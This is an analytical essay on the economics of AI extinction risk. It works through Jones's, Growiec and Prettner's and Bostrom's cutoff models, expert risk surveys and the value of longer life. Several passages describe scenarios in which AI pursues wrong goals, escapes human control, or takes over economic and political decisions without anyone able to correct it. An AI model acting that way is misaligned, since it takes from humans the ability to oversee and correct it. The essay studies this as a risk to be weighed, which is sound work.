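# Does risk aversion favor slowing advanced AI when AI could also prevent deaths and catastrophes?

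## The choice between developing advanced AI and holding back

In the debate over AI risk, advanced AI means systems that can match or surpass the best humans at most kinds of work. The most extreme form is superintelligence, which would be much more capable than any person at nearly everything. Researchers who take the prospect seriously expect large benefits if it goes well, including faster economic growth, cures for diseases, and possibly a way to slow or reverse ageing. Many of them also think it could kill everyone, most likely because people lose control of systems that pursue the wrong goals. The benefits are hard to separate from the danger because, as the economist Charles Jones (2023) observed in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten human existence.

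Risk aversion means preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same average. It does not automatically favor holding back from advanced AI, because the outcome of holding back is uncertain too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year, and that the survivors face a background risk of catastrophe that new technologies other than AI will probably raise. He compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about whether to have a dangerous operation when the untreated disease is also deadly.

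For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI in a world of rapid AI progress, and roughly 30% in a world where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. The slower world still contains AI, so it only roughly represents holding back, but most of its estimated risk comes from other causes. A risk-averse evaluator has no safe option, and which option is riskier depends on the probabilities and on which losses the evaluator most wants to avoid.

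### Whether, when and how carefully

Arguments about "slowing AI" often conflate whether anyone should ever build advanced AI, whether to build it now or later, and how much society should spend on making it safe. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority would include both researchers who want a five-year delay and those who want a permanent ban, although they disagree about whether the technology should exist at all.

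A person can favor building advanced AI and still favor delaying it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that building AI is better than never building it at any risk below 50%. Suppose also that the risk today is 20%, and that a year of safety research would cut it to 15% while 1% of the population died of ordinary causes. Building now gives a person an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. Waiting a year gives 0.99 × 0.85, or about 84%, so this person should prefer to wait a year and then build. If the research cut the risk only to 19.5%, waiting would give just under 80%, and building now would be slightly better. Jones acknowledged in his closing remarks that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling, and that the simple choice between building and never building applies once it has stopped falling.

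How much to spend on AI safety is a separate question from whether to develop AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much it is worth spending to reduce the danger. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Spending can't remove all of the risk, so the justified amount is smaller. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was still justified, even with no weight on future generations. People can accept this result whether they think AI is well worth its risks or wish nobody would build it but expect that somebody will.

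### Expected utility and the value of extra income

Economists compare gambles by expected utility. They use a utility function to assign each outcome a number, multiply each number by the outcome's probability, and prefer the gamble with the higher total. They usually assume that income has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. This implies risk aversion over income, because losing a given amount lowers utility more than gaining the same amount raises it.

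The standard formula has the name constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ) if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption, which is what people spend on living, and γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1, to a quarter if γ = 2 and to an eighth if γ = 3. A coin flip between one's present consumption and three times as much gives, on average, twice present consumption. Instead of the flip, a person would accept a sure amount as little as 1.73 times present consumption if γ = 1, 1.5 times if γ = 2 and 1.34 times if γ = 3.

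The constant ū makes no difference to a gamble over income alone. It matters a great deal once death is among the outcomes, because it fixes how good life is compared with not living. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and then chooses ū to fit what people pay to avoid dying. A year of life in the United States is worth roughly $250,000 by that standard and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so a life-year is worth about six years of consumption. He writes this ratio as v(c). With present consumption as the unit, it makes today's utility 6 whatever γ is, and it gives ū the values 6, 7 and 6.5 for γ = 1, 2 and 3. The formula then yields:

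| Consumption (present = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| 55 | 10.01 | 6.98 | 6.50 |
| Ceiling | none | 7.00 | 6.50 |

A 55-fold rise in consumption is slightly larger than today's gap between the poorest countries and the United States. Going from 10 to 55 times present consumption adds 1.7 units of utility with γ = 1, 0.08 with γ = 2, and about 0.005 with γ = 3. For any γ above 1, utility can't exceed ū, however much consumption grows. Economists call this bounded utility, and it is why a γ of 2 or more in Jones's models justifies so little risk to human survival for the sake of economic growth.

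### The cutoff risk

The choice between building and never building now reduces to one line of algebra. Let p be the one-time probability that developing AI kills everyone, and set the utility of extinction at zero. Developing AI has an expected utility of (1 − p) × U(AI succeeds) + p × 0. It beats never developing AI when that exceeds U(without AI), which happens whenever p is below

p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(AI succeeds).

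The cutoff risk, p*, depends only on the ratio of the value of success to the value of the status quo. If success is worth twice the status quo, p* = 1 − 1/2, or 50%. If success is worth 1.1 times the status quo, p* = 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%.

Risk aversion over income enters through that ratio, because curvature has already squeezed the utilities before anyone divides them. Take an AI that would make everyone ten times richer for good and change nothing else. With the numbers in the table, the cutoff is 28% for γ = 1, 13% for γ = 2 and 8% for γ = 3. (The sum assumes that incomes would otherwise stand still. Ordinary growth without AI would lower all three figures.)

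Setting extinction at zero is less of an assumption than it looks. Adding the same amount to every utility changes no decision, and the general form of the rule uses only differences:

p* = [U(AI succeeds) − U(without AI)] / [U(AI succeeds) − U(extinction)].

The main judgment is how much worse extinction would be than the status quo. Suppose the status quo is worth 1 and success is worth 2. If extinction is worth 0, developing advanced AI is better than holding back only when the risk of extinction is below 50%. An evaluator who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual deaths might value extinction at −1 instead, which lowers the cutoff to one third.

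U(without AI) also has to include the baseline risk of death and catastrophe if nobody builds advanced AI. If there is a 10% chance that some other catastrophe ends humanity without AI, and a successful AI would remove this danger and do nothing else, then the status quo is worth 90% of success and the cutoff is 10%. Curvature doesn't affect this result because both options lead to either survival or extinction, with the same value attached to each. Evaluators should therefore choose the option with the lower chance of extinction, whatever their attitude to risk.

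### Averse to risk in what, and on whose behalf

A person can be more risk-averse about one good than another, so length of life has its own curvature, η (eta). Consider a choice between 40 more years for certain and a coin flip between immediate death and 100 more years. Someone who values every year equally takes the flip, because it averages 50 years. Someone who values a life by the square root of its length takes the certain 40 years, because their value is 6.3 and the flip's expected value is 5.

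The number of people alive is another such good. Jones notes that his planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone, treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies. Each individual faces a 10% chance of dying in either case. He adds that many people feel the two should not count the same, and that this instinct could justify more conservative cutoffs. For example, if value grows with the square root of the share of people who survive, losing a tenth of humanity for certain leaves 95% of the original value, while a 10% chance of losing everyone leaves only 90% on average.

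These attitudes can favor opposite choices. A person who is very risk-averse about income (γ = 3) but values every year of life equally would accept up to an 8% risk of extinction for an AI that makes everyone ten times richer. The same person would accept up to a 50% risk for an AI that doubles everyone's remaining years and leaves incomes unchanged. Calling someone "very risk-averse" therefore doesn't settle which risks they would accept unless we specify what they are risk-averse about. Aversion to losing everyone at once can also favor either choice. It makes an AI disaster look worse than the same expected number of deaths from old age, which happen one by one, but it also makes a nuclear war or an engineered plague look worse. If AI would prevent those, the aversion becomes a reason to build it.

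Whose interests count is a separate question from risk, and two evaluators with identical utility functions and forecasts can disagree about AI because they count different people. A person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also considers everyone who might come to exist. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of human extinction, traces the distinction to the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it kills the living, but people who never exist suffer no harm. On Parfit's total view, a common form of the impersonal view, extinction also destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. Ordinary mortality carries more weight on the person-affecting view, since nearly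 everyone now alive will die within a century. On the impersonal view, new generations replace the old, so the survival of the species becomes the main concern.

### Estimates of the risk of extinction

Applying the cutoff requires an estimate of the actual risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has the most recent figures from a structured panel, although they are for a milder event than extinction. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the median expert gave a probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. By 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. Sudden extinction is only one form of this catastrophe, so its probability should be lower. But the definition excludes a gradual loss of control that kills few people at first. The rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical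 tasks, is the closer match to p in the formula, because p is the risk if somebody builds advanced AI.

The best-known survey, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace, asked researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the most general version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. They disagreed widely, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. Two variants of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives two good reasons to doubt this: the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents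 who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median of 5%.

Kauk also asked 241 language models the question, and their median answer was 10%. He thinks the models are probably repeating the results of published polls, and their agreement adds little to the evidence.

Several people at the leading AI companies gave higher estimates in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list others. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% without a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor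 a coordinated slowdown. These individuals chose to speak up, so averaging their estimates would be misleading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which lists personal estimates from 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), warns that many such figures come without a timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. The definition matters because the formula gives extinction a utility of zero, and a future in which humans survive without power might be worth more or less than that.

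Under the cutoff rule, building advanced AI is justified only if success is worth at least 1/(1 − p) times the status quo. That multiple is 1.05 at the survey median of 5%, 1.11 at 10%, 1.19 at the survey mean of 16.2%, and 2 at Irving's 50%. With γ = 2 and today's value of life, higher income alone can never make success worth more than 7/6 (about 1.17) times the status quo. An evaluator with those preferences who believed the survey mean would therefore turn down even infinite wealth, and would agree to build only if AI also brought some other benefit, such as longer life or protection from other disasters.

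## The case for caution when the gain is higher income

The cutoffs so far compare one fixed level of income with another. To include growth and time, Jones built two models of an AI that makes the economy grow much faster and may kill everyone. He presented them in a 2023 working paper, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published a later version as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He made up the risk figures for illustration. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, he cautions that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. The models are useful for showing which assumptions lead to caution.

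### Running a risky AI for a limited time

In the simpler model, people can switch on an advanced AI, run it for T years and then switch it off for good. Consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs and stays level afterwards. Each year of running brings a probability δ (delta) of extinction. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. People choose T, survive with probability e^(−δT), and if they survive they consume c = c₀e^(gT) forever. The planner picks the T that maximizes

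expected utility = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Population size and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T.

Running the AI a little longer has a benefit and a cost. Consumption rises by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. There is also a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c). The planner should continue while the benefit is larger and stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

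v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The left side is the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, at the income people have reached when the AI stops. The right side is the growth they get per unit of risk. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, so that g/δ = 10. Someone who values a life-year at six years' consumption sees a 1% risk of losing it as equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, so they would accept the risk for 10% more consumption. They would no longer gain from this trade once a life-year is worth ten years' consumption.

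Growth itself brings that moment closer, because richer people get less from an extra dollar and have more to lose by dying. With present consumption as the unit and v = 6 today, the value of a life-year rises as follows:

v(c) = 6 + ln c if γ = 1

v(c) = 7c − 1 if γ = 2

v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5 if γ = 3

For γ = 1, v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when consumption is about 55 times its present level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. For γ = 2, v reaches 10 when 7c − 1 = 10, so c = 11/7, which takes only 4.5 years at the same growth rate.

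| With g = 10% and δ = 1% | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of running AI | 40 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Final consumption (present = 1) | 55 | 1.57 | 1.27 |
| Total risk of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, and a planner with γ = 2 accepts a chance of about one in 23. In a 2025 talk, Jones explained the caution at higher γ by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV and that people who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have.

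Even for the logarithmic planner, the gamble is less attractive than a 55-fold rise in income suggests. With a two-thirds chance of that rise and a one-third chance of extinction, expected utility is 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, which is also the utility of having about twice present consumption for certain. American income per person doubled over the past 40 years anyway, as SIEPR notes.

The result is also very sensitive to δ, the yearly risk. At 2%, g/δ is only 5, and a life-year is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. At 1.5%, the planner with logarithmic utility runs it for just under seven years. Jones points out that our uncertainty about the risk surely covers both 1% and 2%, so someone with logarithmic utility can't tell whether to run AI for 40 years or shut it down today.

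In this model, making the AI safer raises the total risk that the planner accepts. If the yearly risk falls to 0.5%, the logarithmic planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. With γ = 2, the same improvement extends the run from 4.5 years to 11, and the total risk rises only from 4% to 5%. The logarithmic planner uses the extra safety to pursue more growth because, without a ceiling on utility, more growth is always worth having.

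### Building AI once or never

An advanced AI may be impossible to switch off, so in Jones's richer model the choice is between building AI and never building it. Building it carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. Consumption then grows at 10% a year. Without AI it grows at 2%, roughly the American average for the past 150 years. The planner discounts the future at an effective 2% a year, half for mortality and half for impatience net of births.

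The cutoff formula is the same as before, but each utility in it is now a discounted sum over all future years. For γ = 2 the sum is easy to do by hand. Utility in year t is 7 − e^(−gt), where 7 is the ceiling. Added up with the 2% discount rate, this gives

U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

Without AI, U is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, it is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Success is worth only about 5% more than the status quo, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones gets these cutoffs for an AI that raises growth and leaves mortality unchanged:

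| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite income at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These cutoffs fall right across the range of expert opinion. A planner with nearly logarithmic utility would build AI at either the median (5%) or the mean (16.2%) of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and a planner with γ = 3 would refuse at both. With γ = 2 the median is almost exactly at the cutoff. (Much higher cutoffs apply if AI also lengthens lives.)

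The cutoff for γ = 2 was 4.9% in 2023, but in his 2025 talk Jones gave it as "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. A change in discounting may explain the drop. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which summarizes and extends the paper, reports that a later version of the model separates the rate at which people discount their own future from the rate at which the planner discounts future generations. A planner who cares more about later generations also cares more about the ordinary growth they would have enjoyed without AI.

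### Why infinite income hardly helps

Some economists have modeled a singularity, in which machines improve technology so fast that income becomes infinite in a finite time. The right-hand column of the table shows Jones's results for the version most favorable to AI, in which income is infinite from the first day. Even then, for γ = 2, the acceptable risk rises only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

Two fractions account for the 7.1%. Utility today is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite income can add no more than one seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of that gap without AI, once the planner has discounted the future. A singularity contributes the other half, and the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%. The general formula is

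p* = 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1 / [1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r],

where g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. For γ = 3 it gives 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%. With γ = 2, growth of 10% already delivers two-thirds of the benefit of infinite income. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity", which overstates it a little.

The ceiling also applies to individual choices. Leaving aside ordinary growth, an average American with γ = 2 would accept a 5% risk of immediate death only if their income rose by at least 46% for life. They would accept a 10% risk only if their income at least tripled, and no income would be enough for a risk above one in seven. With γ = 1, the same person would accept a 10% risk for slightly less than double their income and a one-in-three risk for 20 times their income.

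When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite income brings infinite utility. Any chance of it, however small, beats every finite alternative. The cutoff is therefore 100%, and a planner should build even an AI that is 99.9999% likely to kill everyone. Jones calls this "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly work with γ above 1. His reaction is reasonable, but it is a judgment about which conclusions are acceptable, not a measure of how much people value income. The absurdity also depends on income being infinite. With γ = 1 and 10% growth, the cutoff is 36%, which is high but not absurd.

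The case for caution about AI depends on the claim that people in rich countries are already close to the maximum utility that income can provide. Bounded utility is not enough by itself. At γ = 1.01, utility has a ceiling of 106, but life today is worth only 6, so infinite income would still improve life enormously, and the cutoff for a singularity is over 93%. At γ = 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the maximum utility, and at γ = 3 they have twelve-thirteenths.

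New products are a reason to doubt that claim. Houlden cites the economist Philip Trammell's argument that infinite wealth buys a better life now than a thousand years ago, because there are better medicines, foods and devices to spend it on. On this view, the ceiling rises as technology advances. If AI raised it by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the singularity cutoff for γ = 2 would more than double, from 7.1% to 15.6%. Part of that increase would arguably be a health benefit counted as income, since medicines are the clearest case of a product that even the richest people could not buy in the past.

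### Extinction that comes later or builds up

In both of Jones's models, people face the whole risk at the start. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also allow it to come later. They argue that explosive growth requires people to hand over the main economic and political decisions to AI, because slow human decision-making would otherwise limit growth. After such a takeover, humanity could die out at once if the AI has the wrong goals, or decades later if the AI starts with good goals but nobody can correct it when circumstances change.

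Their planner compares 1.75% growth without a takeover to much faster growth with one. In their main case, growth rises to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The table gives the most danger that the planner would tolerate in that case and for two other values of γ:

| Danger | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |
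| Chance of extinction after 50 years, on top of a 0.003% immediate risk | 100% | 1.2% | None |
| Yearly risk that rises with consumption towards a limit (value of the limit) | 1.7% | 0.009% | 0.00004% |

The bottom row covers side effects of growth, such as pollution, more dangerous weapons or people's loss of purpose in a world run by machines. An AI with fixed goals might not recognize these dangers or spend anything on reducing them. Growiec and Prettner also try a version without a limit, in which the yearly risk rises in line with the logarithm of consumption. A planner with γ = 1 would still accept a risk that starts at about 0.9% a year and rises by 0.03 percentage points each year. With γ = 1.5 or 2, the tolerable risk is too small for their program to distinguish from zero, because growth soon stops adding much to utility while the danger keeps rising.

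At γ = 0.7 the planner would accept any immediate risk short of certain death, because the discounted value of 30% growth is infinite. Growiec and Prettner therefore find the same broad pattern as Jones, in which the planner is reckless when γ is at or below 1 and cautious when it is higher. They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would nearly always avoid the technology unless it were almost completely safe. Their 0.28% is below even the 0.38% chance of AI doom that they list for superforecasters, who have strong prediction records and are among the least worried groups.

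The effect of patience depends on whether utility has a ceiling, as it does with γ = 1.5 but not with γ = 1. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the tolerable immediate risk from 45% to 88% with γ = 1, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% with γ = 1.5. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept more of this risk, but their figures support this only for the lower γ. A patient planner has more to gain from centuries of compounding if utility has no ceiling. If it has one, ordinary growth eventually brings utility close to it, and a patient planner is willing to wait.

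They also calculate what people should pay for safety if AI is coming anyway. With γ = 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. This is consistent with accepting a 45% risk to get AI at all, because an economy growing at 30% a year makes up for the loss of seven-eighths of its consumption in about seven years. The growth that makes the gamble attractive also makes safety affordable, so a planner who would take the gamble should still spend heavily on improving the odds.

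### What a year of life is worth

The huge fall from 45% to 0.28% in the top row has another cause besides curvature. Jones keeps a life-year worth six years' consumption at every γ. Growiec and Prettner instead use the formula

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

in which utility is zero at C = 1. They set the utility of death at zero and describe C = 1 as the minimum that a person needs to stay alive. Their results imply that C today is about 47,000, so people could survive on one 47,000th of present consumption. If the unit is a dollar a year, the formula treats living on two dollars a year as better than death.

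This makes life fantastically valuable when γ is high, as the formula for v shows:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a life-year, in years of consumption | 11 | 430 | 47,000 |
| Tolerable immediate risk in Growiec and Prettner | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| The same risk if a life-year is worth 6 | 59% | 16% | 8% |

No one behaves as though a year of life were worth 430 years' income, let alone 47,000. With Jones's value of life, the main case gives a cutoff of 16%, close to the survey mean. The planner still becomes more cautious as γ rises, but Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on their unusually high value of life. The sharp break at γ = 1 also disappears. In Jones's model with 10% growth, the cutoff falls from 36% at γ = 1 to 10% at 1.5 and 4.9% at 2.

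Jones's own value of 6 is sensitive to the data used. He spreads a $10 million value of life over 40 remaining years and divides by consumption of $40,000. His later paper on safety spending uses $56,000 for consumption in 2023, which lowers the value to about 4.5. This reverses one of his results. With a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, and a logarithmic planner now runs the AI for five years, at a total risk of about 10%, instead of never starting. The later paper also discounts the 40 years at 1% a year, which raises the value to 5.4, and the planner again never starts. This result shouldn't be given much weight, since ordinary choices of data reverse it twice.

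The cutoffs for building AI once or never are less sensitive to the assumed value of life. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, halving the value of a life-year to 3 raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 8.7%, and doubling it to 12 lowers the cutoff to 2.6%. With γ = 1, the cutoff is 50% when a life-year is valued at 3 and 24% when it is valued at 12. Every planner accepts more risk when the value of life is lower, but at any value in this range the planner with γ = 2 accepts much less risk than the one with γ = 1.

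The cutoffs also depend on how bad the AI disaster is. If extinction is as far below zero welfare as the status quo is above it, the cutoff in Jones's model falls from 4.9% to 2.5% for γ = 2, and from 36% to 22% for γ = 1. If the disaster instead left people alive with half the welfare of the status quo, the cutoffs would rise to 9% for γ = 2 and 53% for γ = 1. With attitudes to income fixed at γ = 2, the definition of disaster can change the cutoff by a factor of nearly four.

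All these calculations also use one number, γ, to represent both how people feel about gambles and how willing they are to let consumption vary over time. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that these two traits may differ, and that it is unclear whether either is much of a guide to people's willingness to risk extinction.

### What happens without AI

The limited-run model assumes that growth stops whenever the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should because rejecting it means permanent stagnation. Houlden added 2% growth for the years without AI and let the risk accumulate. For nearly logarithmic utility, the best running time fell from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer used AI at all.

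A calculation for γ = 2 shows how this can happen. Suppose AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk, and the discount rate is 2%. If income would otherwise stand still, a year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing a future worth 300, an expected loss of 3. The year also raises consumption permanently by 10%, which is worth 5, so using AI is worthwhile. If income would grow 2% a year without AI, the future is worth 325 and the expected loss is 3.25. AI then adds only eight percentage points of growth, to people who will be richer anyway, so the gain is worth only 2 and the planner leaves the AI off.

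The all-or-nothing model already assumes 2% growth without AI, but growth might be slower, which would raise the cutoff. Growiec and Prettner mention ageing populations and diminishing returns to research, and they cite an OECD forecast of long-run stagnation. For γ = 2, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to 7.3% if growth without AI were 1%, and to 12% if there were none. A planner with γ = 2 who expects stagnation could therefore accept more than twice the risk that Jones's table allows, though still less than the survey mean.

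Jones also assumes that humanity faces no risk of extinction without AI. Adding a constant risk from other causes has little effect on the cutoffs if AI leaves that risk unchanged, because it acts like a slightly higher discount rate, but it can have a large effect if AI removes the risk. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year, or roughly one in ten per century, and a successful AI brings it to zero. The cutoff then rises from 36% to 40% for γ = 1 and from 1.9% to 6.6% for γ = 3, so the proportional gain from protection is largest for the planner who cares least about extra income.

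Growiec and Prettner doubt that the protection is worth much. They think AI could also increase the other dangers, for example by designing pathogens. They estimate that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, perhaps one or two orders of magnitude less with nuclear and biological weapons, and only decades with an AI that nobody has made safe. A hazard rate of 0.01% a year fits their range better than 0.1%. Removing that hazard would raise the γ = 3 cutoff from 1.9% to only 2.4%.

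## The case for accepting risk when the gain is longer life

A planner with γ = 3 would turn down infinite income if it carried a 3% risk of extinction, but would accept a risk of about 25% for an AI that also doubled life expectancy. Jones reasoned that an AI able to raise growth to 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease, so he added a version of his build-or-never model in which AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. If the death rate is constant throughout life, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so the cut raises it from 100 years to 200.

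The first two columns of cutoffs below are his. The last column uses the same formula with growth held at 2%, so that longer life is the only benefit.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Half the mortality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 25% |

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Someone who dies of heart disease and someone who dies in an AI catastrophe both lose their remaining years. Extra income adds less utility as people get richer, but each extra year of life is worth about as much as the years people already have. In his limited-run model, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), where δ is yearly extinction risk and m is ordinary mortality, so survival depends only on the sum δ + m. An AI that added 0.3 percentage points of yearly extinction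 risk and removed 0.5 points of ordinary mortality would raise everyone's chance of survival.

The last column is calculated by valuing a stream of equally good years at 1/r, where r is the discount rate plus the death rate. Jones discounts at 1%, so r is 2% without AI and 1.5% with it. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, and γ adds at most three percentage points. Without discounting, doubling life expectancy would double the value of the future, and the cutoff would be 50%. A planner who cares little about extra income should therefore judge AI mainly by its effect on how long people live.

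### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom centers his argument on longer life and counts only people who are alive today. He answers the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He thinks other writers are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because holding back isn't safe either.

In his own comparison, a heart patient who forgoes surgery can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of dying on the operating table but gives the patient many healthier years if it works. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skillful surgeon might become available.

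Refusing treatment does have a downside, as the analogy implies, but the comparison makes the case for launching superintelligence look stronger than it is. Surgeons know roughly how often bypass patients die because they have operated on so many of them, whereas nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. The patient also has only months left without surgery, while the average person has about four decades. A closer comparison would be a healthy 33-year-old considering an untested operation against old age.

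Bostrom turns the analogy into a model with two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without it and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate m, average remaining life is 1/m years, so its quality-adjusted length is q/m. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives more quality-adjusted life on average when

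(1 − p) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀.

Rearranging gives the cutoff:

p* = 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

This is the general cutoff rule with years of life in place of utility. Bostrom sets average remaining life at 40 years without superintelligence, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. With it, he assumes 1,400 years. If quality stays the same, p* = 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, p* = 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The formula gives these cutoffs for other cases:

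| Average remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Twice the quality |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 0% | 50% |
| 45 years | 11% | 56% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The exact figure of 1,400 matters less than it seems to, since 200 years already gives a cutoff of 80%. Higher income alone can't justify the doubling in quality of life in the right-hand column. With γ = 2, even infinite income makes a year of life only a sixth better, so most of the doubling would have to come from better health or something else that money can't buy today.

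### What the 97% figure claims

On Bostrom's assumptions, launching superintelligence raises average remaining life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a launch had a 96% chance of killing everyone immediately, the average would still be 0.04 × 1,400, or 56 years, compared with 40 years without superintelligence.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk. Although he titles his table of cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk", he concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The simple model leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI, counts a person's thousandth extra year as fully as the first, and gives no weight to future generations.

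Bostrom's model, like Jones's planner, doesn't distinguish between a 96% chance of killing everyone and definitely killing 96% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, and it's hard to see why the first should be much better.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees with Bostrom that an aligned superintelligence would have excellent prospects of radically extending life, but rejects his conclusion. He objects that Bostrom's calculation measures the well-being of existing people but ignores most of what they want, including a future for later generations, and that nobody has asked for their consent. He expects that ordinary people would dismiss the question of what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and that few would answer even 1%. He offers no survey to support this guess, but it is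 a fair warning against inferring people's preferences from a life-expectancy calculation.

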